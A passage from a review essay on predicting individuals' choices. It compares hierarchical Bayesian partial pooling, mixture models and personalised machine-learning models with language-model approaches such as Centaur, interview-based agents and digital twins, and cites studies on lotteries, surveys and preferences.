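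Nilsson and colleagues also found that prospect theory can produce loss aversion without its loss-aversion parameter. If the value function has an exponent of 0.5 for gains and 0.6 for losses, a gain of 100 is worth 10 and a loss of 100 counts as about 16, even with no extra weight on losses. An analyst who estimates both exponents may therefore misjudge how loss averse someone is. Pooling people's data doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the same problem can affect the whole population's estimates in the same way.

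### Tests on choices made a week later

In the later study, *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014) used data from 64 people who each chose one lottery from each of 138 pairs and did so again a week later, with 38 of the pairs repeated. They fitted two models to the first session's choices, prospect theory and a rival called TAX, in which people shift attention from better outcomes to worse ones. They fitted each model both separately for each person and hierarchically, then predicted the choices in the second session.

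With all 138 choices, the two methods gave the actual choices almost the same average probability. The differences were below half a percentage point and not statistically significant. With only 14 of the choices, the hierarchical version of TAX did better by about four percentage points. This matches the formula, in which the population matters much less once the person's record is long.

The hierarchical method also did better on a second measure, deviance, even with all the data. Deviance is −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual choices, so lower is better. Random guessing would score 191. For prospect theory, deviance was 149 with separate fits and 141 with hierarchical ones, equivalent to giving each of the 138 actual choices a probability of about 58% and 60% respectively. For TAX, the difference was smaller (149 and 146).

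The measures disagree because average probability rewards overconfidence. Suppose someone takes the option that the model favours 75% of the time. A model that correctly gives this option a probability of 0.75 scores an average of 0.625 on the actual choices. An overconfident model that gives it 0.95 scores higher, at 0.725. Deviance, where lower is better, penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it ranks the two models correctly, at about 1.1 and 1.6 per choice. The hierarchical fits estimated people to be less consistent, which made their predictions less extreme. Deviance is the better guide here for an analyst who needs accurate probabilities, and it gives the hierarchical method a small advantage.

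Scheibehenne and Pachur also used group averages from the first session to predict each person's choices without using any of that person's own data. With 14 choices per person and very wide assumptions about plausible parameter values, hierarchical averages gave actual choices a probability of 63%, compared with 58% for averages of separate fits. A few badly estimated individuals can distort an ordinary average, but the hierarchical model gives them less weight.

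Later researchers have also used the population distribution to choose which questions to ask. A method by Delquié and colleagues selects each question to be as informative as possible about a person's risk or time preferences, given how those preferences vary across people. Adaptive questioning needs a set of plausible values before the person's first answer, and the population data provide it.

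### How much Dutch participants' choices revealed

*Heterogeneity in Risky Choice Behaviour in a Broad Population* (von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström, 2009) shows how much a person's own choices can narrow down where they fall within the population's range. In the experiment, 1,422 people from a representative Dutch sample each made 28 to 56 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The model described each person with four parameters: aversion to risk, aversion to losses, preference for learning the outcome early or late, and how often they chose at random.

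To make the parameters easier to interpret, the researchers converted them into risk premiums. A risk premium is how much average payout a person would give up to avoid the risk, so a negative premium means the person likes risk. For a 50-50 lottery between €25 and €65, the premiums of the middle 80% of the population ranged from −€3.30 to €11.90. The researchers then estimated the same kind of range for one woman in the sample.

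| Information about her | Middle 80% of plausible risk premiums |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, income, wealth and other characteristics | −€3.14 to €11.59 |
| The same characteristics and her choices | €4.61 to €7.67 |

Knowing her characteristics hardly narrowed the population's range, but knowing her choices narrowed it by about four-fifths. This is consistent with the earlier findings on identifiers and purchase histories. Across the sample, age, education and the other measured characteristics were significantly related to risk preferences but explained only a small part of the differences between people.

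Other people's choices helped estimate some parameters but not others. One woman chose the safer lottery whenever the riskier one could pay nothing or lose money. Her loss aversion could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 75, because none of her choices set an upper limit. But over that range, her risk premium for a 50-50 lottery between a €15 loss and a €25 gain varied only from €13.73 to €14.47, so the analyst could predict her choices well without knowing her exact loss aversion. Her choices contained almost no information about when she preferred to learn the outcome, so the estimate of that preference stayed close to the population's distribution.

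A third woman's choices followed no clear pattern. The model classified her as probably choosing at random and left its estimates of her preferences as uncertain as before. Fitting a model to her choices alone could have produced precise-looking parameters from noise.

When 178 students at Tilburg University did the same experiment, their median risk premium for the lottery between €25 and €65 was about €3.50, compared with €6 in the general sample. The students also differed less from one another. Only 1% had a loss-aversion parameter above 10, compared with more than 20% of the general sample. A model that used students as its population would therefore pull its estimates for other people toward the wrong mean, and too strongly.

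Von Gaudecker and colleagues estimated people's parameters but did not test them on held-out choices. The narrower ranges show how much each person's data informed the estimates, assuming the model's formula is right.

### Hierarchical Bayes in consumer research

Market researchers use the same approach to estimate how much each customer values the features of a product. In a typical survey, each customer chooses between products that differ in price, brand and other features. The model gives every feature a utility, called a partworth, and adds the partworths to get the product's utility. One customer's choices alone are too few to estimate a dozen partworths, so the model assumes that each customer's partworths come from a population distribution and estimates that distribution's mean and covariance matrix, Σ, from everyone's choices.

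The covariance matrix lets the model predict one preference from another. Suppose price sensitivity and liking for a shop's own brand have a correlation of 0.6 across customers. If a customer is clearly two standard deviations more price-sensitive than average, the model predicts that they like the shop's own brand 1.2 standard deviations more than average, even if they have never faced a choice involving it. Separate fits would give the analyst no basis for this prediction. But if price-sensitive customers in the target market don't share this liking, the model makes a mistake that separate fits would avoid.

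The amount of shrinkage also depends on what the analyst assumes about Σ before seeing the data. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) explains that tighter assumptions pull individuals' estimates more strongly toward the group mean. The paper also reports refitting a simplified version of its model with tighter and looser assumptions to check whether the main results changed. This check is sensible whenever each person has made few choices, because the data then do little to correct a poor assumption.

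### Why shrinkage harms unusual people

Partial pooling reduces the average error across the population, but it can increase the error for people far from the mean. For a person whose true α differs from the population mean by d, partial pooling beats their own average only if

d² < 2t² + s²/n

With t = 0.2, s = 0.6 and nine choices, the limit on d is about 0.35. If the population mean is 0.7, separate fits would be better for anyone with an α below 0.35 or above 1.05, which is about one person in twelve if α is normally distributed. Someone who likes risk, with an α of 1.3, would get a combined estimate of 1.0 on average and appear indifferent to risk. The mean squared error of that estimate would be 0.10, compared with 0.04 for an estimate from their own choices alone.

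In Scheibehenne and Pachur's data, some people had extreme parameter estimates in both sessions, so the estimates probably reflected real characteristics. But the hierarchical model still pulled them strongly toward the mean. For the parameter that measures how consistently people choose in the TAX model, the correlation between sessions was 0.74 with separate fits but only 0.29 with hierarchical ones.

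The pull was so strong partly because the consistency parameter trades off with the curvature of the utility function, as described earlier. This trade-off makes s²/n large for both parameters, which lowers the weight on the person's own data. When Scheibehenne and Pachur fixed the consistency parameter, the estimates of curvature shrank much less. Analysts who want to describe individuals should therefore be careful with hierarchical estimates of single parameters, even when the model predicts well.

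### Types of people

A model can avoid pulling unusual people too far toward the population mean by allowing for several types, as Fudenberg and Puri's model does, and pulling each person's estimate toward their own type. Suppose that 80% of the population has an α of 0.6 and 20% has an α of 1.1. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, as before. One person's nine choices give an average α of 1.1. A model with a single normal distribution gives this average a weight of 0.5 and estimates the person's α at 0.9, which nobody in the population has.

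A mixture model compares how likely the person's choices are under each type. An average of 1.1 is about 23 times as likely from someone of the smaller type, but the larger type has four times as many people, so the odds are about 5.7 to 1 that the person belongs to the smaller type, a probability of 85%. The estimate is then 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.6, or about 1.03. If the person does belong to the smaller type, the mixture model reduces the error from 0.2 to about 0.07.

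Types can also differ in the theory they follow. Harrison and Rutström (2009) fitted a mixture of expected utility theory and prospect theory to choices between lotteries, and each theory accounted for a substantial share of the choices. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) used a hierarchical model to estimate which reference point each person uses to separate gains from losses. The most common were the status quo and the security level, the best of the options' worst outcomes. If one lottery pays at least €20 and the other might pay nothing, a person who uses the security level treats anything below €20 as a loss.

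How much a theory improves predictions can also depend on a person's type. Fudenberg and colleagues fitted prospect theory separately to three groups in the Zurich data. In one group, people behaved almost as if they valued lotteries at their average payout. Predicting that they did exactly this gave an error of 39.90, which prospect theory reduced only to 30.74. In another group, prospect theory reduced the error from the same rule from 150.10 to 43.87.

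But a population may not divide into types. Von Gaudecker and colleagues chose a continuous distribution because a small number of types seemed unable to reproduce the variety in their data. If people vary continuously, a mixture model wrongly pulls its estimates for people between two types toward one type or the other. The better way to choose between the models is to compare how accurately they predict held-out choices.

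### Borrowing from similar people

A model can also give more weight to data from people who resemble the target. In *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users*, Yang, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this with health data from phones and wearable devices. They trained on the first half of each person's record and tested on the second. The table gives the errors of the simpler of their two network designs.

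| Training data | Loneliness, 0–100 scale | Sleep efficiency | Glucose after meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the target | 33.20 | 0.399 | 2,760 |
| Only the target | 18.81 | 0.451 | 3,825 |
| The target and everyone else, unweighted | 21.75 | 0.387 | 2,538 |
| People in the target's cluster | 17.10 | 0.366 | 2,755 |
| Everyone, weighted by similarity | 16.85 | 0.372 | 2,905 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 13.85 | 0.340 | 5,825 |

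The method learns the weights during training and also makes the target person's model differ more from those of dissimilar people. Models trained on only the most similar and most dissimilar people often did better than models trained on everyone.

Adding everyone else's data without weights made predictions of loneliness worse than using the target person's data alone, but it improved predictions of sleep. The new method did best on both, but it failed badly on glucose, where each person had only about ten days of data. With so few observations, its weights kept fluctuating during training. Choosing whose data to borrow also requires data about the target person, so selective borrowing is least reliable for people with little data of their own, who need it most.

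### Judgements of taste

In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), a small personal dataset beat a much larger pooled one at predicting which mobile app screens a designer would prefer. Twenty professional designers judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated screens. Two designers agreed on the better screen 62.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The team fine-tuned a network already trained to assess screens on different sets of these labels.

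| Further training | Labels | Correct choice of better screen | Correct choice and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| Random sample from all designers | 360 | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| All designers | 7,200 | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| The designer being predicted | 360 | 60.2% | 34.4% |

The personal models beat the pooled model by 2.7 percentage points while using a twentieth of the labels. This is evidence that personal data helps, but the improvement is modest, at about three of each designer's 120 test pairs.

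The pooled model did better when it also had to predict whether the designer found the screen "better" or "much better". This may not require much information about the designers. They chose "better" in about 75% of cases, so a model that always predicted "better" and identified the preferred screen 57% of the time would score about 43%.

None of the networks predicted a designer's choices as well as another designer's answers would. Copying a randomly chosen colleague's answer to the same pair would be right 62.4% of the time over the whole dataset, while the personal models were right on 60.2% of the test pairs. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in judging an unfamiliar screen, and no amount of information about the designer can replace that judgment. Other people's answers to the same problem were also hard to beat in the 2018 competition.

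Peng and colleagues did not test a partially pooled model, which could learn what designers have in common from all 7,200 labels and then adjust to each designer. They also did not measure how many personal labels a model needs. The 360 used for training are more than most people would be willing to provide.

### When differences outweigh the consensus

In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) trained partially pooled models on ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people rated mostly faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. One network summarises some of a person's judgements in four numbers, and a second uses those numbers and a description of the item to predict the person's other judgements. None of the test raters were in the training data, so the model's only information about them came from the judgements given to the first network.

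In one task, 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen so that those with similar personalities were close together. The population's average arrangement had a correlation of 0.295 with a person's held-out arrangements, compared with 0.309 for the person's own earlier arrangements and 0.338 for a model that combined the two.

The table gives correlations between predicted and actual ratings.

| Ratings | Own ratings used | Others' average for the same item | Personal model |
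|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of faces | 20 | 0.590 | 0.622 |
| Artworks, 551 raters | 100 | 0.436 | 0.575 |
| Artworks, 129 students in Japan and China | 100 | 0.478 | 0.508 |
| Fashion, the same students | 100 | 0.430 | 0.362 |
| Landscapes, the same students | 100 | 0.483 | 0.464 |

Personal data helped a little with faces and a lot with artworks in the larger sample. For fashion and landscapes, the personal model did worse than the average of other people's ratings, because its description of the images was too poor for data about the student to make up for it.

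Higashi attributes the difference between faces and art to how people disagree about each. People mostly agree on which facial features are attractive but weight them differently, whereas with art they differ mainly in whether they prefer figurative or abstract works. In the larger sample, the average rater preferred figurative works by only 0.62 standard deviations, measured across raters, and 28% preferred abstract ones. Those 28% were one end of a single continuous distribution of preferences, not a separate type.

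Pulling someone toward the consensus can do the most damage here. Suppose a rater's own ratings put them half a standard deviation on the abstract side, and the model gives those ratings a weight of 0.5. The estimate is then 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.06, which is on the figurative side, so the model would recommend the kind of art this person likes less. More ratings from this person would correct the mistake, as would estimating the true spread and giving their ratings a higher weight.

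The spread depends on who is judging as well as on what they judge. The students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks and showed far less of this reversal, so the 28% does not apply to art lovers in general. Students who went against the consensus about art were no more likely to do so about fashion or landscapes, so disagreeing with the majority in this way is not a stable trait. An analyst should therefore estimate t separately for each kind of judgement and, where possible, for each group of people.

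### When the population model leaves little to gain

Personal data add less when a model trained on many people already predicts everyone well. Olayinka (2026), in *HB-PVI*, tested this by recognising everyday activities from phone sensors worn by 47 people. Predicting each person's activities with a model trained on the other participants gave an average F1 score of 0.904. F1 combines the share of detected activities that are correct with the share of actual activities that the model detects, and a perfect score is 1.

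Adjusting a small part of the network to ten labelled minutes from the target person raised F1 by only 0.002 on average. F1 rose by more than 0.01 for 11% of people and fell by more than 0.01 for 4%. When more of the network was adjusted, average F1 fell, and 26% of people had a drop of more than 0.01. This suggests that ten labels were too few to fit the extra parameters.

Olayinka also counted each label as a loss of 0.001 in F1 and used a rule that collects another label only if its expected benefit exceeds that loss. The rule collected none from any of the 47 people. Ten labels would have meant a loss of 0.01, five times the average gain. The result would change if collecting labels took almost no effort, as when an app records choices that people make anyway.

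An earlier model for the same participants gained much more from personal data, rising from 0.880 to 0.926 with six labels per person. The two studies differ in training and testing, so the comparison is only suggestive. The formula's t measures the differences between people that the population model has not explained. Sensor readings contain information about how a particular person moves, so a model that uses them well has a smaller t, which leaves less for personal labels to improve.

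## Large pretrained models given a person's history

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it about how people think and behave. To predict one person's choices, an analyst can add to the prompt (the text that the model continues) information about that person, such as past choices, survey answers or an interview. As in partial pooling, the prediction then draws on data about both a population and an individual.

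Suppose the prompt lists twenty of a person's choices between lotteries, describes a new pair labelled A and B, and stops just before the answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If "A" gets 0.6 and "B" gets 0.2, the predicted chance that the person takes A is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. The model's weights stay the same, as TabPFN's do when it receives a table of lotteries.

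A hierarchical model calculates how much weight to put on the person's own choices. A language model has no such formula, so it may give a long record too little weight or copy the last choice in it.

The analyst can also train a small add-on to the model. In a low-rank adapter, each large matrix of weights W stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, L₁ and L₂:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is a layer's input, Y is its output, and α sets the strength of the adapter. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adds only 16,000. An analyst could train an adapter on one person's answers, but the best-known example trains it on many people's choices and puts the individual's record in the prompt.

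### Centaur

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They used Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments, an average of 178 choices per person. They transcribed every session into text, including the instructions, options and any feedback. The training loss counted only the participants' responses, so the adapter did not learn to predict the instructions.

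In the first test, the team trained on 90% of the people in each experiment and tested on the rest. They measured error as the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual response). Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the adapter 0.58, and a collection of behavioural models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual response. Centaur did better than the behavioural models in all but one experiment.

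The adapter had not been trained on these participants, but the prompt contained each one's earlier choices in the session. The behavioural models, including prospect theory, used one set of parameters for everybody. Some of them update after each outcome a participant receives, but none could adjust its parameters to the person. The comparison therefore favours Centaur, and its lead does not show that it would beat a behavioural model fitted to the individual.

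A smaller analysis in the same paper did fit parameters to individuals. Participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler rule did not, then wrote a new rule. It combines counting the positive ratings with giving priority to the most reliable experts:

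weights = σ · (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) · (1, 1, 1, 1)

Each person has their own σ and noise level. If only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B, a person will tend to choose A if their σ is 0.9 and B if it is 0.5. On the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, this rule scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5, so two parameters per person were enough to match a model with 70 billion. But the researchers designed the rule using the same participants' choices, so its score on new data could be worse.

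In the second kind of test, which used new tasks, the behavioural models took their parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Behavioural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option in a task that had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The domain, logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

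Guessing among three options would score ln 3, or about 1.10, so the behavioural model did little better than guessing in the second task. Andrews and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with economic models transferring better than black boxes. Their black boxes were trained on only one or a few sets of lotteries, whereas Centaur was trained on 160 experiments, on top of Llama's general training. Centaur could also adapt to each participant's first choices in the new task, while the behavioural model's parameters stayed fixed.

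### Predicting the next choice and generating a whole session

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the broadest criticism of Centaur, arguing that the model proposes no mechanism of cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even data unrelated to human thought. This is mainly an objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind. A predictor can be useful without explaining anything, but it matters which regularities it relies on. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), also critical of Centaur, points out that the model receives the full trial-by-trial history of the session.

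Access to a person's history can make prediction look easier than it is. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines, and the better machine changes halfway through. They choose the first machine 55 times and then the second 45 times. A rule that always repeats the person's last choice predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but it would never switch machines if it had to generate a session from its own choices.

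*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Centaur has this weakness by replacing the participant's choices in the prompt with Centaur's own, so that any errors would carry forward. In a task like the one above, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less when it had to generate them. In some runs it stayed with the first machine after the change.

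In a second task, from Centaur's training data, people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised behavioural model, but the sessions it generated lacked this pattern. In the third task, which was not in the training data, participants had to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards. The specialised model both predicted and generated behaviour better than Centaur.

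These tests have limits too, because the choices to be predicted in the first task came from a simulated learner, and the prediction test in the second had only six participants. Namazova and colleagues also followed Centaur's original procedure and fitted each behavioural model to all participants together. They note that this disadvantages these models, because researchers usually fit them to each participant separately.

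In the original paper, Binz and colleagues had already run Centaur on its own choices in the exploration task, where it earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. The critics looked at how the share of good choices changed over the session, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), a group that included many of the same researchers, later reported in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that Centaur's adapter improved predictions on further tasks outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence against the view that Centaur only works on familiar experiments, but the test again measured prediction from a record of real choices.

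The failure to generate behaviour may matter little to an analyst who wants to predict only a person's next choice. It may matter more to one who wants to simulate a customer's next fifty purchases, because there are no real choices to correct the model along the way.

### Interview-based agents

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used interviews in place of past choices. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. Participants also completed surveys and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later.

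On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, the agents gave the same answer as their participant 68.85% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The main result, 85%, is the first figure divided by the second. Agents given only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on this scale, matching about 58% of answers. Agents given instead a paragraph that the participant had written about themselves scored 70%.

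The interview therefore improved predictions by about 11 percentage points over demographics, a large gain. The main comparison did not include a baseline that predicts the most common answer to each question. This baseline needs no information about the individual and could do well on questions where most people agree.

The results were weaker for choices involving money. Participants played five economic games, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interview agents' average error in these games did not differ significantly from that of the demographic agents. An interview about someone's life and opinions may contain little information about how they share money, even when it helps predict their survey answers.

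### Digital twins

Park and colleagues did not release the interviews to everyone. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public alternative, *Twin-2K-500*, from the answers of 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions. The questions covered personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and purchases, and took each person almost two and a half hours. A digital twin here is a language model whose prompt contains one person's answers. For testing, the researchers kept 88 questions from 17 tasks out of the prompt, and participants answered those questions again in a later wave.

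Accuracy is one minus the distance between two answers divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The twins scored 71.72%, participants' own repeated answers 81.72% and random guessing 59.17%. The twins' score is 88% of the participants' own, but the score for random guessing is already 72% of it. The twins closed 56% of the gap between random guessing and the participants' own consistency.

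This test included no demographic prompt. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) added one in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, when they invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They also tested an empty prompt, with no information about the person. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) reanalysed 68 questions from the original test. The table shows all four evaluations.

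| Source of the prediction | Park and colleagues, exact match | Toubia and colleagues, closeness | 2026 reanalysis, closeness | New studies, closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own answer on another occasion | 81.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | – |
| Model with the full history | 68.9% | 71.7% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Model with demographics | about 58% | – | – | 74.6% |
| Model with no personal information | – | – | – | 73.4% |
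| Random guessing | 27.0% | 59.2% | – | 62.9% |

In the new studies, the model given no personal information achieved 88% of the full twins' improvement over random guessing. Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points compared with giving it 14 demographic variables, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The history did help to tell people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. It averaged 0.197 with the full history, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with the empty prompt. Twins can rank people more accurately without getting closer to their actual answers. If two people answer 2 and 4, predicting 3 and 5 is off by one point each, the same as predicting 3 for both, but only the first prediction shows who answered higher.

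Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A rule that predicts each question's average answer for everyone can score well on that measure, because some questions get higher answers than others from nearly everybody.

### Predicting the average answer instead

The averages from the new studies also allow a rough comparison with a rule that predicts the participants' mean answer for everyone. Measure squared error in units of the variance of people's answers, so that this rule has an error of 1. Suppose the twins' mean is off by d standard deviations, their answers have a correlation of r with people's, and their standard deviation is k times as large. The twins' error is then

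1 − r² + (k − r)² + d²

The average d was 0.352 and the average r was 0.197. For an outcome with these values, the error is at least 1 − 0.039 + 0.124 = 1.085, whatever k is. So the mean answer would predict individuals better than their twins, even though the twins have hundreds of facts about each person.

The analyst can calculate the mean only after some people have answered the question, and can then use the same answers to correct the twins by shifting their mean and shrinking the differences between them. In the example, the best correction lowers the error to about 0.96, 4% below the error of the mean answer. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes such corrections. The uncorrected twins' average answer was 3.08, compared with 2.72 for people, and adding question averages from a subsample of people removed this gap.

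*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines whether accurate twins reduce the number of people a survey needs. If the analyst uses the twins' answers to estimate the population average more precisely, the share of respondents saved is about the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.197 would save only about 4%.

### How predictions improve with more history

Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, varied the length of the record directly. They gave GPT-4 a customer's past choices about dividing money between two assets, each equally likely to pay out, and asked it to recommend new portfolios. The customers were 100 simulated people, with preferences estimated from real participants in the experiment by Choi, Kariv and colleagues. Their utility was

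U = u(better payout)/(2 + β) + (1 + β)·u(worse payout)/(2 + β)

Here β measures disappointment aversion, and u is a power function with risk aversion ρ, which equals 1 − α in the earlier notation. At β = 0.275, about the average in the human data, the worse payout gets a weight of 56% instead of 50%.

The researchers estimated β and ρ from GPT's recommendations and compared them with the customers' true values. For risk aversion, the slope relating the estimates to the true values was 0.002 after one choice, so GPT's recommendations did not reflect the customers' preferences. The slope was significantly positive with 10 choices and kept rising with 25, 75 and 175, though much of the increase occurred at the smaller sample sizes. For disappointment aversion, the slope stayed close to zero, and no sample size gave a significantly better result than a single choice.

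An own-history model of the right form would need very little data here. Suppose asset 1 costs more per dollar of payout, and the customer buys less of it. If p₁ and p₂ are the prices and x₁ and x₂ the payouts bought, the customer's choice satisfies

ln(p₁/p₂) = ln(1 + β) + ρ · ln(x₂/x₁)

The simulated customers make no mistakes, so two such choices at different price ratios are enough to solve for both parameters. For example, a customer who buys 2.12 times as much of the cheaper asset at a price ratio of 2, and 4.16 times as much at a ratio of 3, has ρ = 0.6 and β = 0.275. GPT did not find β even with 175 choices.

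The mistake matters most when prices are close. This customer buys equal amounts of both assets whenever the price ratio is below 1.275. At a ratio of 1.2, a recommendation based on the right ρ but no disappointment aversion would give them 36% more of the cheaper asset.

The simulated customers followed the formula exactly, which favored the theory, but GPT showed the same pattern when given 25 real choices from each of 323 people. It learned something about their risk aversion and little about their disappointment aversion. These results come from an early model with a simple prompt. A newer model that can run code might fit the formula itself, as the one in the lottery-valuation tests often did.

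#### Evidence from 2026

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) shows that statistical methods learn slowly at first. The task was to use a person's past choices between pairs of responses to work out which language model would suit them best.

| Past choices | Correct model for the user |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 40 | 57% |

Accuracy was 48% both with no history and with five choices, so the first five choices did not improve it. It rose more between 20 and 40 choices than over the first 20, which suggests that more data would still help. Another method estimated each user's taste and predicted the features of each response. After 40 choices, it achieved a quarter of the benefit of a rule given the user's true taste and the actual responses.

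A very short record can slightly improve predictions if the model is trained to use it. *HumanDec* (2026) compares three versions of a model that predicts people's responses to images. One received the person's previous four responses, one received another person's responses to the same four images, and one received neither. The typical probability given to the actual response was 23.1% with the person's own history and 22.8% with no history. Another person's history did not help, so the small gain came from information about the individual. The share of correct predictions did not differ significantly.

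In an earlier check with one person, adding the person's history to the prompt of a model trained without such histories roughly halved the probability it typically assigned to the person's actual response. Analysts who add a person's record to a fine-tuned model's prompt should therefore check that the record improves the model's predictions.

Longer interviews also have diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of the transcript, their agents still scored 0.79 relative to the participants' own consistency, compared with 0.85 with the full transcript and 0.71 with only demographics. A fifth of the interview gave more than half of the improvement. For the digital twins, a summary one-tenth the length of the full record worked about as well.

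More history cannot make up for missing information about the present. *NextMe-800* (2026) uses months of video from wearable cameras to predict what a person will do next. Language models given the 50 most recent events tended to predict that the current activity would continue, while people often switched because of something they saw. At the finest level of detail, simply predicting that the person would repeat their last action scored higher than any of the models.

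Extra steps in the procedure, such as generating several answers and choosing one, can also improve predictions. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) sets out a way to separate their effect from the value of a person's history by giving different procedures the same personal information when they predict answers from 188 interviewees.

### New games and options described in words

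Language models have a clearer advantage when no one has faced the problem before. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) started with a game in which each player requests between 11 and 20 units of money and earns a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. They wrote prompts for different depths of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture that best matched a sample of fewer than 200 human choices. They then tested this mixture on 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 new ones.

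In the average game, the agents gave people's actual choices 3.41 times as much probability as the same model did without these prompts, and 2.44 times as much as game theory did. A revised version of the paper, Manning and Horton (2026), adds that the agents also beat a cognitive hierarchy model, a behavioural theory in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason.

The prompts had to be based on a theory to work in new games. An instruction to pick a number between 6 and 9 might reproduce how people share $20, but it makes no sense when they have only $5. An instruction to be "self-interested but fair" can apply to both amounts.

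However, this evidence is about populations. Each of the 4,500 participants played one game, so there was no personal history to use, and the mixture shows how common each kind of reasoning is but not who uses it. To predict individuals, the researchers would need several games from each person, some to infer that person's depth of reasoning and others to test it.

Language models can also predict choices between options that a behavioural model cannot process. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, participants chose between options described only in words, such as one with appealing consistency but no surprisingly high rewards. A fine-tuned GPT-4o predicted the majority choice in 87 of 100 test problems and did better than methods that added behavioural theory. For lotteries described in numbers, combinations of theory and machine learning still did better than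 the language model. These predictions were also of the share of people who chose each option.

The earlier comparison between theory and machine learning therefore changes most for problems that are new or that analysts cannot easily reduce to a few numbers. The language model can also use a person's history in almost any form, but companies' records differ greatly from the long surveys used to build the digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes a lack of published work on twins built from existing data, such as loyalty-card records and repeated customer surveys.

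### Compressed variation and unrepresentative training text

Digital twins differ from one another much less than people do. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin was closer to the model with an empty prompt (a distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to its own person (0.252). In the 2026 reanalysis, every twin gave the same answer on 21 of the 68 questions.

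Some shrinkage is useful, because predictions should vary less than noisy answers do. But the twins' answers often shrink toward the model's typical answer, which may be far from the human average, and on some questions they don't vary at all. In one choice between lotteries, every twin in Toubia and colleagues' study took the safer option, while the participants were split. Only 4% of twins refused a risky vaccine that about 45% of participants refused. On a question about the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% of twins answered correctly, so they couldn't reproduce the participants' mistakes.

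The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may contribute to this. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after such training on Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101 with data from 208,021 people. The assistant versions almost always predicted people's responses less well, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In one family of models, this gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations, although the versions without this training kept improving, so a newer assistant does not necessarily predict a person's responses better.

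In the only direct test of a model built to predict behaviour, the twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than the GPT versions. This may be because Centaur is built on an older Llama model, or because of the format of the surveys. Newer general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1.

In the same 2026 paper, adding personal details (age, nationality, education and questionnaire results) to the prompt changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The details may have made little difference because the prompts already contained each participant's earlier responses in the session, which can be more informative than demographics. Personal details might still help with the first few responses, when the record is short.

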